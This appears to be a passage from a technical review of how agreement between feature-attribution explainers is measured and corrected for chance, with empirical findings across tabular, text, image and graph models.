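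## How is agreement between two rankings measured?

Researchers usually report the agreement between two rankings as a single number, but the same two rankings can score 0 on one measure and 0.86 on another. Some measures only check which features are in both top-k sets, while others compare positions, signs or the order of every pair of features. Several measures also give high values for two random rankings when k is large, so a value of 0.8 can be very weak evidence of agreement.

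Suppose a model approves or rejects loan applications using seven columns, and two explainers score the columns for one applicant. A positive score means the column pushed the model towards approval. The rank, in brackets, depends only on the size of the score.

| Column | Explainer 1 | Explainer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Income | +0.40 (1) | +0.30 (2) |
| Debt | −0.31 (2) | −0.35 (1) |
| Loan size | −0.22 (3) | +0.21 (3) |
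| Years in job | +0.15 (4) | +0.11 (5) |
| Checking balance | +0.09 (5) | +0.02 (7) |
| Savings balance | +0.08 (6) | +0.12 (4) |
| Age | −0.03 (7) | −0.05 (6) |

### Agreement on the top k and on chosen features

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked data scientists what they count as a disagreement and turned the answers into six measures. Four of them look at the top-k sets. Write $T$ and $T'$ for the top-k sets of the two explainers. Feature agreement is the share of features that the sets have in common:

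$$\text{feature agreement} = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{k}$$

The other three also divide by k but count only some of the shared features. Rank agreement counts those at the same position in both rankings, sign agreement counts those with the same sign, and signed rank agreement counts those that match in both position and sign.

The two explainers' top five features have income, debt, loan size and years in job in common, so feature agreement at k = 5 is 4/5 = 0.8. Only loan size has the same position in both rankings, so rank agreement is 1/5 = 0.2. The explainers give loan size opposite signs but agree on the signs of the other three shared features, so sign agreement is 3/5 = 0.6 and signed rank agreement is 0.

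The remaining two measures apply to a set of features that the user chooses. Rank correlation is Spearman's coefficient,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

where $m$ is the number of chosen features and $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s positions when each explainer ranks only those features. Pairwise rank agreement is the share of pairs that both explainers put in the same order. For all seven columns, the squared differences add up to 12 and $\rho$ is 0.79. The explainers agree on the order of 17 of the 21 pairs, so pairwise rank agreement is 0.81. A user who only wants to know whether income matters more than debt would get a pairwise rank agreement of 0, because the explainers order those two columns differently.

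### Jaccard overlap, Hamming distance, Kendall's tau and rank-biased overlap

Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared features by the number that appear in either set:

$$J = \frac{|T \cap T'|}{|T \cup T'|} = \frac{r}{2k-r}$$

where $r$ is the number of shared features. In the example it is 4/6 = 0.67. For one pair of top-k sets, Jaccard overlap and feature agreement contain the same information, but their averages over many inputs don't. Overlaps of 4 and 4 give the same average feature agreement as overlaps of 3 and 5, yet the average Jaccard overlap is 0.67 in one case and 0.71 in the other. A reader therefore can't convert a published average from one measure to the other.

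*The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024) uses a related score for text explainers. When two explainers each select k items, the score equals $(1+J)/2$, so it runs from 0.5 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets. Our example would score 0.83.

Structural Hamming distance counts the edges that are in one set but not the other. For two top-k sets it is $2(k-r)$, or 2 in the example, and a lower distance means the sets are more similar. Its maximum grows with k, so the distance can rise even when the sets share a larger fraction of their edges. *Towards Faithful and Consistent Explanations for Graph Neural Networks* (Zhao, Luo and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare repeated runs of one explainer. On a mutagenicity dataset, GNNExplainer's average distance between runs rose from 1.12 for the top edge to 4.78 for the top six.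 But the largest possible distance rose from 2 to 12, so by this formula the share of edges in common increased from 44% to 60%.

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Without ties, it is twice the pairwise rank agreement minus 1, so the example has a tau of (17 − 4)/21 = 0.62. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) points out two drawbacks of tau. Both rankings must contain exactly the same items, and every rank counts equally. Swapping the top two features lowers tau as much as swapping the bottom two, although a user who reads only the top three would see only the first swap.

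Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap to give high ranks more weight and to allow for incomplete lists. It is a weighted average of feature agreement at every depth. For complete rankings of $n$ features, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, use the form

$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{d=1}^{n} p^{\,d-1}A_d + p^n A_n$$

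where $A_d$ is feature agreement at k = $d$, and $p$, the persistence, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the weights fall. A low $p$ concentrates almost all the weight on the first few ranks.

Rank-biased overlap depends heavily on $p$. In the example, $A_1$ is 0 because the explainers disagree about the top column, while $A_2$ and $A_3$ are both 1. The overlap is 0.48 at $p = 0.5$, where half the weight is on $A_1$. It rises to 0.86 at $p = 0.9$, mostly because 48% of the weight then lies beyond the seventh rank, where the formula counts the agreement as 1.

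Some software leaves out the last term, which lowers the scores. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which compares the results of AI search engines, notes that two identical lists then score only about 0.41 at $p = 0.9$ and a depth of five.

### What two random rankings would score

Suppose both rankings are random, with every order of the $n$ features equally likely. Each feature in one top-$k$ set then has a probability of $k/n$ of being in the other, so the expected overlap is $k^2/n$. Dividing by $k$ gives an expected feature agreement of $k/n$. This rises with $k$ and reaches 1 at $k = n$, where both sets contain every feature.

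For the top 5 of 7, chance feature agreement is 0.71. It also can't fall below 0.6, since two sets of five out of seven share at least three features. The probability that the sets share exactly $r$ is

$$P(r) = \binom{k}{r}\binom{n-k}{k-r}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which gives 10/21 for three shared features, 10/21 for four and 1/21 for five. Two random rankings would thus reach our "good" feature agreement of 0.8 or better 52% of the time. The problem arises with real data too, because Krishna and colleagues used k = 5 on a dataset of criminal defendants that has seven features.

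If two rankings of $n$ features are random, they have the same feature at any given position with probability $1/n$. Rank agreement is the fraction of the top $k$ positions where the rankings match, so its expected value is also $1/n$ for any $k$. For seven features, that is 0.14.

For Jaccard overlap, putting the expected overlap into the formula gives

$$\frac{k^2/n}{2k-k^2/n} = \frac{k}{2n-k}$$

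or 0.56 here. This is only approximate, because the average of a ratio isn't the ratio of the averages. The exact value from the three probabilities above is 0.57. Kendall's tau and Spearman's coefficient average 0 for random rankings, and pairwise rank agreement averages 0.5. The expected rank-biased overlap is $(1-p^n)/(n(1-p))$, which follows from replacing each $A_d$ with $d/n$.

| Measure | Example | Random rankings |
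|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement, k = 5 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| Rank agreement, k = 5 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Sign agreement, k = 5 | 0.60 | 0.36 if signs are coin flips |
| Signed rank agreement, k = 5 | 0 | 0.07 if signs are coin flips |
| Jaccard overlap, k = 5 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Structural Hamming distance, k = 5 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 0.79 | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.62 | 0 |
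| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.75 |

The two rankings are more similar than most pairs of random rankings. Two random rankings would put four or fewer pairs of columns in opposite orders only 3.5% of the time. The top-5 overlap doesn't show this similarity because it ignores the order within each top five and leaves out only two columns.

Averaging over many inputs makes small differences from chance easier to detect. Chance feature agreement at k = 5 has a standard deviation of 0.12 for one input but 0.012 for the average of 100 independent inputs, so an average of 0.8 would be well above chance. But independence is a strong assumption. If each explainer gives nearly the same ranking for every applicant, averaging over 100 applicants reduces the standard deviation very little.

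For small explanations of large models, the overlap expected by chance is so low that it hardly matters as a baseline. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) uses the same Jaccard formula for circuits in a language model with 32,491 edges, and gets a chance overlap of 0.003 for circuits of 200 edges. Mahale notes that beating chance at that scale isn't evidence of much.

### Correcting for chance

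The usual correction comes from research on feature selection, where an algorithm picks the columns on which to train a model and may pick different ones each time. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection* (2007), wanted a measure that grows with the overlap, has fixed limits and has the same expected value for random sets of any size. Her index is the overlap above chance as a share of the largest possible overlap above chance:

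$$I = \frac{r-k^2/n}{k-k^2/n}$$

Identical sets score 1 and random sets average 0. In the example, the overlap of 4 gives (4 − 3.57)/(5 − 3.57) = 0.30, down from a feature agreement of 0.8. Dividing the top and bottom by k gives the equivalent form

$$I = \frac{\text{feature agreement} - k/n}{1-k/n}$$

which lets a reader correct a published average of feature agreement, provided that k and $n$ were the same for every input.

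Kuncheva tested the index on ten random orderings of features. It stayed around zero at every set size, while Jaccard overlap rose as the sets grew. Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, repeated the experiment with 100 random sets at each size and saw the same pattern. They also checked 15 measures from the literature against five requirements, and none met all five. Jaccard overlap met all except correction for chance.

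Kuncheva's index needs both sets to be the same size, but graph explainers often return sets of different sizes, for example when the user keeps every edge above a threshold. Nogueira and colleagues generalise it to any number $M$ of sets of any size:

$$\hat\Phi = 1-\frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{f} s_f^2}{\frac{\bar k}{n}\left(1-\frac{\bar k}{n}\right)}, \qquad s_f^2=\frac{M}{M-1}\,\hat p_f(1-\hat p_f)$$

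Here $\hat p_f$ is the share of sets that contain feature $f$, and $\bar k$ is the average set size. With two sets, a feature in only one of them has $s_f^2 = 0.5$, and every other feature has 0. In our top-5 sets, checking and savings balance each appear in only one set, and the formula again gives 0.30. If we instead keep every column with a score above 0.10 in magnitude, Explainer 1 keeps four columns and Explainer 2 keeps the same four plus savings balance, which gives 0.69. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale on which values below 0.40 are poor agreement and values above 0.75 are excellent, so changing the cut-off moves our two explainers from "poor" to the upper part of "intermediate to good".

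These corrections assume that every set of k features is equally likely. They give the wrong baseline for explainers that always return a connected piece of the graph, because such pieces tend to overlap in the middle. On a chain of four edges, two random sets of two edges have an expected feature agreement of 0.50, but two random connected sets have 0.56.

A uniform random ranking is also a very easy baseline to beat when two explainers, or two runs of one explainer, start from the same model. Hwang and colleagues therefore compare repeated runs with a Mallows model, which starts from one shared ranking and adds noise. The probability of a ranking is proportional to $q$ raised to the number of pairs it orders differently from the shared ranking. With $q = 0.4$, a ranking with one swapped pair is 0.4 times as likely as the shared ranking, and one with two swapped pairs is 0.16 times as likely.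 This baseline tests whether two rankings differ by more than a chosen amount of noise, rather than whether they have anything in common. But the result depends on $q$, and Hwang and colleagues chose values that roughly matched the variation they observed.

### Ties, near-ties and signs

Explainer 1 scores checking balance at 0.09 and savings balance at 0.08. If those two scores were swapped, both explainers would have the same top 5, and the corrected agreement would rise from 0.30 to 1. Every measure based on ranks treats this gap of 0.01 the same as the gap of 0.09 between income and debt. Comparing the raw scores would avoid this problem only if the two explainers' scores were on the same scale, which they usually aren't.

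A gentler option is to treat near-equal scores as tied and average over the ways of breaking the tie. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) derives the rule that when a tied group spans the cut-off, each member's weight is the fraction of possible tie-breaks that place it above the cut-off. Checking balance and savings balance would each count as half a member of Explainer 1's top 5, so the overlap would be 4.5 and feature agreement would be 0.9.

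Exact ties can inflate agreement when software breaks them in a fixed order. For example, on a graph with 20 edges, one explainer might give non-zero scores only to edges 10 and 11, and another only to edges 15 and 16. If the software fills the other three places in each top 5 in the order of the data file, both sets include edges 1, 2 and 3. Feature agreement is then 0.6, although no edge has a non-zero score from both explainers. Correcting for chance lowers it only to 0.47. Corsi and Urbano found the same inflation in search results when they broke ties by document number.

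A variant of Kendall's tau called tau-b allows for ties across the whole ranking:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C-D}{\sqrt{(N-N_1)(N-N_2)}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the same and opposite orders, $N$ is the total number of pairs, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of pairs tied in each ranking. *MCIR* (2026) reports a distance based on tau-b next to one based on top-k Jaccard overlap, because two explainers can select the same top features and still order the rest very differently.

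Feature agreement, Jaccard overlap and all the whole-ranking measures above ignore signs if the ranking is by magnitude. In the example, they count loan size as a match, although one explainer scores it as a reason for rejection and the other as a reason for approval. Sign agreement detects this mismatch, but two explainers can give a feature opposite signs and both be correct. Suppose a linear model gives a column a weight of +2 and the applicant's value is −1. The gradient is +2, since a higher value would raise the output, while gradient times input is −2, since the actual value gives a lower output than a value of zero would. Explainers such as GNNExplainer give edge weights between 0 and 1, so no scores are negative, and sign agreement between two such explainers is the same as feature agreement.

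### Substitutes and structural roles

Checking and savings balance may carry much the same information. If so, choosing one instead of the other is a small difference, but feature agreement counts it the same as swapping income for age. Feature selection has the same problem, which Sechidis, Papangelou and colleagues (2019) address in *On the Stability of Feature Selection in the Presence of Feature Correlations*. One remedy is to group the correlated features and compare groups. With the two balances in one group, our explainers agree perfectly at k = 5. But grouping also makes chance matches more likely. In our example, it raises the expected Jaccard overlap of two random top-5 sets from 0.57 to 0.63. *MCIR* reports such a group-level overlap in addition to the exact one, which is sensible for this reason.

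Kamp and colleagues found that two explainers of a text model often pick different words from the same phrase, for example "the" rather than "ships". When they compared phrases instead of tokens (words or pieces of words), average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69 on their scale from 0.5 to 1. They conclude that explainers agree more on phrases, citing chance levels of 0.54 for tokens and 0.57 for phrases. But those chance levels assume four selected tokens per text, whereas the 0.61 and 0.69 come from a rule that often selects more. Kamp and colleagues also shuffled each explainer's scores and applied the same selection rule. Agreement after shuffling averages about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases, so the measured agreement is only about 0.03 above chance in both cases. Most of the apparent gain seems to come from phrases being easier to match by chance.

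Two different edges in a graph can play the same structural role. Xu and colleagues studied molecules with two interchangeable nitro groups. In these molecules, one explainer could select the bonds of one group and another explainer the bonds of the other. Every measure of overlap would then be 0, even though the network computes the same values for both groups. Counting two edges as the same when a symmetry of the graph swaps them would solve this, but few pairs of edges with similar roles are exactly symmetric.

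Goel, Maladkar and colleagues, in *Disagreement in Graph Neural Network Explanation Methods*, use a looser comparison based on centrality, a measure of how well connected a node is. For each graph, they average the centrality of the nodes that an explainer selects. They then compare two explainers by the cosine distance between their lists of averages. On a protein dataset, the explainers selected different nodes, but the distance between them was almost zero on one centrality measure. Goel and colleagues conclude that the explanations are alternatives to one another.

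That conclusion needs a chance level, which the paper doesn't report. Average centrality varies between graphs, so two explainers that chose nodes at random would both get high averages on densely connected graphs and low ones on sparse graphs. The cosine distance between the two explainers could therefore be small too.

Goel and colleagues also found high Jaccard overlap between PGExplainer and two gradient-based explainers on citation networks, but only because all three had selected every neighbour within the model's reach, just as any two rankings overlap completely when $k = n$.

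### Comparing values across k

Here are the two loan rankings again, with every possible cut-off:

| k | Overlap | Feature agreement | Jaccard | Hamming distance | Rank agreement | Corrected index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
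| 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 2 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.14 | undefined |

From k = 4 to k = 6, feature agreement and Jaccard overlap rise, structural Hamming distance stays the same, and the corrected index falls below zero. The corrected index is the most useful measure here, since the overlap at k = 6 is as small as it can be, with each explainer leaving out a different column. Feature agreement, sign agreement, Jaccard overlap and Hamming distance therefore can't be compared across values of k unless the chance level for each k is also reported.

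Kuncheva's index can be compared across values of k, because 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical sets at every k below $n$. At k = $n$, only one set is possible and the formula becomes 0/0. The index is also coarse when k is close to $n$. With seven features, it can only be −0.4, 0.3 or 1 at k = 5, and −0.17 or 1 at k = 6, so it needs to be averaged over many inputs.

Rank agreement can also be compared across k for a fixed number of features $n$, because its chance level is always $1/n$. When it falls as k grows, as Krishna and colleagues observed, positions are matching less often further down the rankings. Comparing datasets requires another adjustment, because chance rank agreement is 0.14 with seven features but 0.05 with twenty. Kendall's tau, Spearman's coefficient and pairwise rank agreement don't involve k when they cover the whole ranking. Rank-biased overlap doesn't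 either, but its values are comparable only for the same $p$ and the same number of features.

For graphs, how to correct for chance agreement depends on whether explanations keep a fixed number of edges or a fixed fraction. If every explanation keeps 10 edges, chance feature agreement is 0.5 for a molecule with 20 edges and 0.01 for a protein with 1,000, so each graph's score must be corrected before averaging. If every explanation keeps the same fraction, chance agreement equals that fraction for every graph, apart from rounding, so it is enough to correct the average once.

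## How much do explainers disagree in practice?

Measured agreement between explainers ranges from almost perfect to almost none. Explainers usually give similar rankings when they compute similar quantities on a simple model, but those that compute different quantities on a language model can rank the words almost independently of each other. Studies from 2025 and 2026 found the same range as earlier ones, but most compare only one pair of explainers, so the broader comparison by Krishna and colleagues is still the best place to start.

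Before running any experiments, Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at three American companies in technology and finance. Of the 25, 22 said they almost always used several explainers on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often run into disagreement. The data scientists typically looked at the top 5 to 10 features, and 24 of the 25 thought that the raw scores of different explainers weren't comparable. The 84% is a share of people rather than predictions, and the researchers recruited them through explainability groups and mailing lists, so it doesn't measure how often two explainers disagree.

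### Tabular data

The experiments compared six explainers: LIME, KernelSHAP, the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the input. These make 15 pairs. The tabular datasets included COMPAS, with seven features about criminal defendants, and German Credit, with 20 features about loan applicants. Krishna and colleagues increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling error probably accounts for little of the disagreement.

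For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of explainers had a negative rank correlation on "multiple" defendants (10 of 15 in an earlier version of the paper). The explainers may disagree less than this suggests, because "multiple" could mean a handful of the 1,198 defendants in the test set, and with only seven features, two explainers that agree fairly well on average will sometimes have a negative correlation. Two random rankings would have one about half the time.

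The gradient and SmoothGrad agreed strongly with each other for every measure, model and value of k, as did gradient times input and integrated gradients. Agreement between a method from one pair and a method from the other was much weaker.

This split follows from the formulas. In a linear model, the gradient and SmoothGrad both rank features by weight, while gradient times input and integrated gradients (with a zero baseline) both rank them by weight times value. A feature with a large weight and a value near zero therefore ranks near the top under one method and near the bottom under the other, even though neither explainer has made an error. Sarpong and Commey think most reported disagreement is of this kind, and write that it would be strange if a plain gradient and KernelSHAP agreed.

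Explainers disagreed at least as much on the neural network as on logistic regression. Krishna and colleagues suggest that complex models are harder to explain correctly, so different explainers make different mistakes. That may be true, but explainers can also disagree without making mistakes, because quantities that are equal for a linear model can differ for a nonlinear one. In the three-edge model above, the gradient and integrated gradients disagreed about edge c even though both calculations were exact.

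Rank agreement fell as k grew. Its chance level is the same for every k, so the explainers agreed more about the top features than about those further down, which helps readers who look only at the top two or three. Feature agreement is harder to interpret here because chance alone gives 0.71 at k = 5, and Krishna and colleagues count anything below 0.75 as a non-trivial disagreement.

Overall disagreement didn't change drastically on two larger datasets, one of them with 128 features. But LIME and KernelSHAP had a substantially lower rank correlation with the other explainers on the largest dataset.

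*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares overall SHAP and LIME feature rankings for a model of loan defaults and finds the biggest disagreement at the very top. LIME's top feature, whether the applicant owns a home, is only eleventh for SHAP. The two top-10 lists share eight features, and SHAP and LIME put 20 of the 28 pairs of these features in the same order (Kendall's tau = 0.43). With so few features, this is not clearly better than chance (p = 0.18). The tau also leaves out home ownership, which isn't in SHAP's top 10, and so makes the two rankings look more alike than they are.

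LIME's randomness probably can't explain a gap this large. Two runs of LIME with different random seeds had a rank correlation of 0.944 in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026). SHAP and LIME had a correlation of 0.52 on the eight shared credit features, though the datasets differ, so the comparison is rough. A high correlation over the whole ranking can also hide changes at the top. Hwang and colleagues found that rerunning SHAP could change the top three features while the scores barely changed.

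### Text

For text, Krishna and colleagues explained a recurrent network that sorts news items from the AG News dataset into four topics. They set k to 11, about a quarter of the words in an average text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of explainers, so their two rankings had the same word in fewer than one in ten of the top positions.

But rank agreement is a strict measure on long inputs, and two random rankings of about 44 words would score only 0.02. Feature agreement was much higher for some pairs. The gradient and gradient times input, for example, shared 61% of their top 11 words, against 25% by chance. With Kuncheva's correction for chance, that becomes 0.48, which is substantial agreement for two explainers that were among the worst matches on COMPAS. LIME had an average rank correlation of 0.27 with the other explainers, and KernelSHAP only 0.11.

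The choice of model can matter as much as the choice of explainers. Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021), in *Order in the Court*, compared five explainers on two kinds of text model: a BiLSTM, which is an older recurrent design, and DistilBERT, a small transformer. They explained 500 texts from each of five datasets and calculated Kendall's tau over all the words. The average was 0.43 for the BiLSTM and 0.11 for DistilBERT, leaving out comparisons between a method and its own SHAP variant. These are some of the individual results:

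| Explainers | Dataset | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and integrated gradients | IMDb film reviews | 0.65 | 0.11 |
| LIME and integrated gradients | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | IMDb film reviews | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.87 | 0.05 |
| Integrated gradients and Grad-SHAP | SST-2 film-review sentences | 0.97 | 0.50 |

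A tau of 0.87 means the two explainers put about 93% of word pairs in the same order. At 0.05, they agree on about 52%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. DistilBERT was slightly more accurate than the BiLSTM on both of these datasets, so poor training doesn't explain the drop.

Part of the drop may be estimation error. Grad-SHAP uses random sampling to estimate a quantity closely related to integrated gradients, so the two should agree on any model, but their tau fell from 0.97 to 0.50.

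Neely and colleagues were responding to Jain and Wallace, who had argued that attention weights (the weights with which a model combines information from different words) are poor explanations because they correlate weakly with other explainers. Neely and colleagues reject this standard, by which at most one of the five explainers could be close to correct on DistilBERT. They argue that several rankings can be equally faithful to the model, and that people may not be able to say what the right order is beyond a few strongly positive or negative words.

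Kendall's tau counts every pair of words equally, so those other words influence it a lot. But this can't fully explain the low agreement on text. When Kamp and colleagues compared only the words that each explainer selected, agreement was still just 0.03 above the level for shuffled scores, on a scale from 0.5 to 1.

Two studies from 2025 give very different figures for language models. *Hybrid Attribution Priors for Explainable and Robust Model Training* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.8 between LIME and SHAP scores on Banking77, a dataset of customers' questions to a bank. LIME and SHAP both hide words and measure how the output changes, so their scores should be relatively close. The figure is also a Pearson correlation of raw scores, which can be high because both explainers give large scores to the same one or two words, even if they rank the rest differently.

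*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) compares LIME with a version of integrated gradients on 10,880 commonsense questions. The two methods rank candidate explanations of an answer rather than single words. Their rankings agreed moderately overall, but they ranked the same candidate first only about 20% of the time. Agreement by chance is one divided by the number of candidates, so it would also be 20% with five candidates.

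Explainers of text models therefore still often disagree, as early work found. These two figures can't show whether disagreement has grown or shrunk, because one is a correlation of word scores and the other a match between top candidates, and neither is comparable with the rank agreement on AG News or Neely and colleagues' tau.

### Images

In Krishna and colleagues' image experiments, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored regions of an image, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a rank correlation of only 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

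The agreement may come from the choice of explainers rather than the larger units, because both changed at once. LIME and KernelSHAP both hide regions and fit a regression to the results. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had already disagreed on tabular data. The regions were also outlines of whole objects from an existing dataset, so a typical image has only a few to rank. If every image had two regions, an average correlation of 0.90 would mean that the explainers chose the same order for 95% of images.

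The unit probably does matter, though. Krishna and colleagues report that the other pairs of gradient methods disagreed similarly strongly over pixels, even though some of those pairs had agreed well on COMPAS.

### Graphs

Rezaei and colleagues drew each explainer's top 10 to 90% of edges on graphs from BA2Motif, a dataset of random graphs with either a small ring or a house shape attached. The network has to tell which shape is attached. The drawings show that explainers highlight different parts of the same kind of graph, but they don't measure how often this happens. The larger selections also have little room to differ, because any two sets that each contain 90% of the edges must share at least 89% of their members.

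High overlap can be just as uninformative. On the citation networks used by Goel and colleagues, where nodes are academic papers, only PGExplainer, Grad-CAM and CAM (the method on which Grad-CAM builds) agreed with one another, and they were the three that had returned every neighbour within the model's reach. Overlap between the other explainers was low.

Such trivial agreement can happen when a threshold decides the size of the explanation. Suppose a paper has four neighbours and two explainers score all four above 0.5. Their sets are identical and the Jaccard overlap is 1, even if the explainers rank the neighbours in opposite orders. Comparing the top two neighbours would reveal the difference, as would reporting how much of the neighbourhood each explainer kept.

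*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (He, Rafiey and colleagues, 2025) compared GNNExplainer with a simple rule that gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. On an artificial task in which a one-layer network predicts whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours, the two lists of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.998, where 1 means they are proportional.

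The match arises because GNNExplainer adjusts each edge's weight by gradient descent. The weight moves towards 1 if raising it always helps the prediction and towards 0 if raising it always hurts, whether the effect is small or large. GNNExplainer therefore loses most of the information about the size of the gradient, so its ranking can differ from a ranking by raw gradients even when both favour the same edges. It also gives scores near 0 to edges that don't matter and to edges that count against the prediction. He, Rafiey and colleagues recovered the second kind by running GNNExplainer again with the opposite class as its target.

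The similarity was 0.85 for a four-layer network that predicts a node's distance from the nearest infected node. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because cosine similarity tends to be high for any two lists without negative numbers. On a large graph, random scores between 0 and 1 would have a similarity of about 0.87 with the simple rule if every edge had a positive gradient, and 0.61 if half did.

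The argument also requires that an edge's gradient not change sign as the edge's weight goes from 0 to 1. He, Rafiey and colleagues found that few edges' gradients changed sign when the network classified single nodes, but almost all did when it classified whole graphs such as molecules. GNNExplainer still resembled the simple rule on whole-graph tasks, perhaps because in most networks more gradients flipped from positive to negative than from negative to positive.

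Even a single explainer can select very different edges for the same molecule, depending on what the user asks for. *MPGE* (2026) describes a method that returns one set of edges to keep so that the prediction stays the same, and another set to delete so that it changes. On five molecular datasets, the average Jaccard overlap between the two sets ranged from 0.01 to 0.26. Some of this low overlap comes from the sets' different sizes. If the method keeps ten edges and deletes one of those ten, the overlap is only 0.1. Still, an explainer that looks for sufficient edges and another that looks for necessary ones could easily overlap this little without either being wrong.

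Xu and colleagues cite a study by Kosan and colleagues in which repeated runs of the same explainer had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.5. If an explainer's own runs overlap that little, an overlap of 0.5 with a different explainer is not evidence that the two methods disagree.

### How practitioners choose between conflicting explanations

Krishna and colleagues also ran a user study with 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from companies. Each person saw five pairs of explanations for the COMPAS network, with all seven features and their scores. In 68% of responses, people said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed.

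That percentage is hard to interpret because the paper contradicts itself about how it chose the examples. The main text says they were chosen for high disagreement, but an appendix says they had the highest rank correlation for each pair of explainers. About a third of responses reported agreement despite the selection for disagreement if the main text is right, whereas the appendix would mean that two thirds reported disagreement even where the explainers' rankings were most similar.

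People's judgements matched the measurements for individual pairs of explainers. Everyone who compared the gradient with SmoothGrad saw at least some agreement, and everyone who compared the gradient with integrated gradients saw at least some disagreement.

When people saw two explanations that disagreed, they answered "it depends" 38% of the time and otherwise chose one of the two. They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that involved it, and gradient times input in only 7%. Many of their reasons didn't depend on what the two explanations showed. About a third concerned a method's general merits, such as its theory or how recently it was published, and another 23% were that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data.

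About a third of the reasons people gave for choosing one explanation over another were that it fitted their intuition better. This is a risky way to choose if the purpose is to find out whether the model does something unexpected. For example, if a model relies heavily on a defendant's race, a user who expects prior convictions to matter most might reject the explanation that reveals this.

Of the 25 participants, 14 said they had met disagreements in their own work. Twelve of those 14, the 86% reported in the paper, used ad hoc rules or didn't know how to resolve the disagreements. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. The other two said they would use a metric such as fidelity.

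## Do the edges kept at a small size stay in at a larger size?

Edges kept at a small size always stay in at a larger size if the explainer scores every edge once and the user cuts that one ranking at different points. The selections are then nested, so the top 3 edges are all in the top 5. If the explainer instead searches or optimises again for each size, the selections need not be nested, because the best set of five edges can leave out some or all of the edges in the best set of three.

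People tend to read a small explanation as the core of a larger one. A chemist who sees three bonds at one setting and eight at another will probably assume that the three are the most important of the eight. If the explainer runs a new search at each size, that assumption can be wrong even if both selections are the best possible for their size.

### The best sets in the three-edge model

The earlier model $f = \min(1, a+b) + 0.4c$ is small enough to check every set of edges. Its output is 1.4 when all three edges are present.

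| Set | Fall in output if removed | Output if only this set is kept |
|---|---|---|
| {a} | 0 | 1 |
| {b} | 0 | 1 |
| {c} | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| {a, b} | 1.0 | 1 |
| {a, c} | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| {b, c} | 0.4 | 1.4 |

Removing edge c lowers the output by 0.4, more than removing any other single edge. The most damaging pair to remove is {a, b}, which lowers the output by 1.0 and does not include c.

No single ranking gives the best selection at both sizes. If c comes first, the top two edges lower the output by only 0.4, and if a and b come first, the top edge has no effect on its own. An explainer that returns {c} at size 1 and {a, b} at size 2 is therefore correct at both sizes, and any explainer with nested selections must do worse at one of them.

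Under sufficiency, by contrast, the best single edge to keep is either a or b, each of which preserves an output of 1. The best pair is either {a, c} or {b, c}, each of which preserves all 1.4. A solver could return {a} and then {a, c}, which are nested, but it could also return {a} and then {b, c}, which are optimal too but not nested.

The results of the two tests are reversed if the model needs a and b together, with output $ab + 0.4c$. The best single edge to keep is then c, but the best pair is {a, b}, so the kept sets are not nested. The best removals are {a} and then {a, c}, which are nested. In these examples, nesting fails for removals when edges can replace each other, and for sufficiency when edges need each other. If edges don't interact, the best k edges are the k with the largest contributions, so the best sets are nested under both tests.

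### Searching again for each size

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which moves down a search tree from the full graph by removing one node at a time. If a removal disconnects the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest connected piece.

The subgraphs along any one branch are nested. But the explanation is the best-scoring subgraph among the ends of all branches, and with a different size limit it can come from a different branch. Yuan and colleagues mention that users can also take subgraphs of other sizes from inside the tree. These are nested if they all come from the same branch, but may not be if the user takes the best one at each size.

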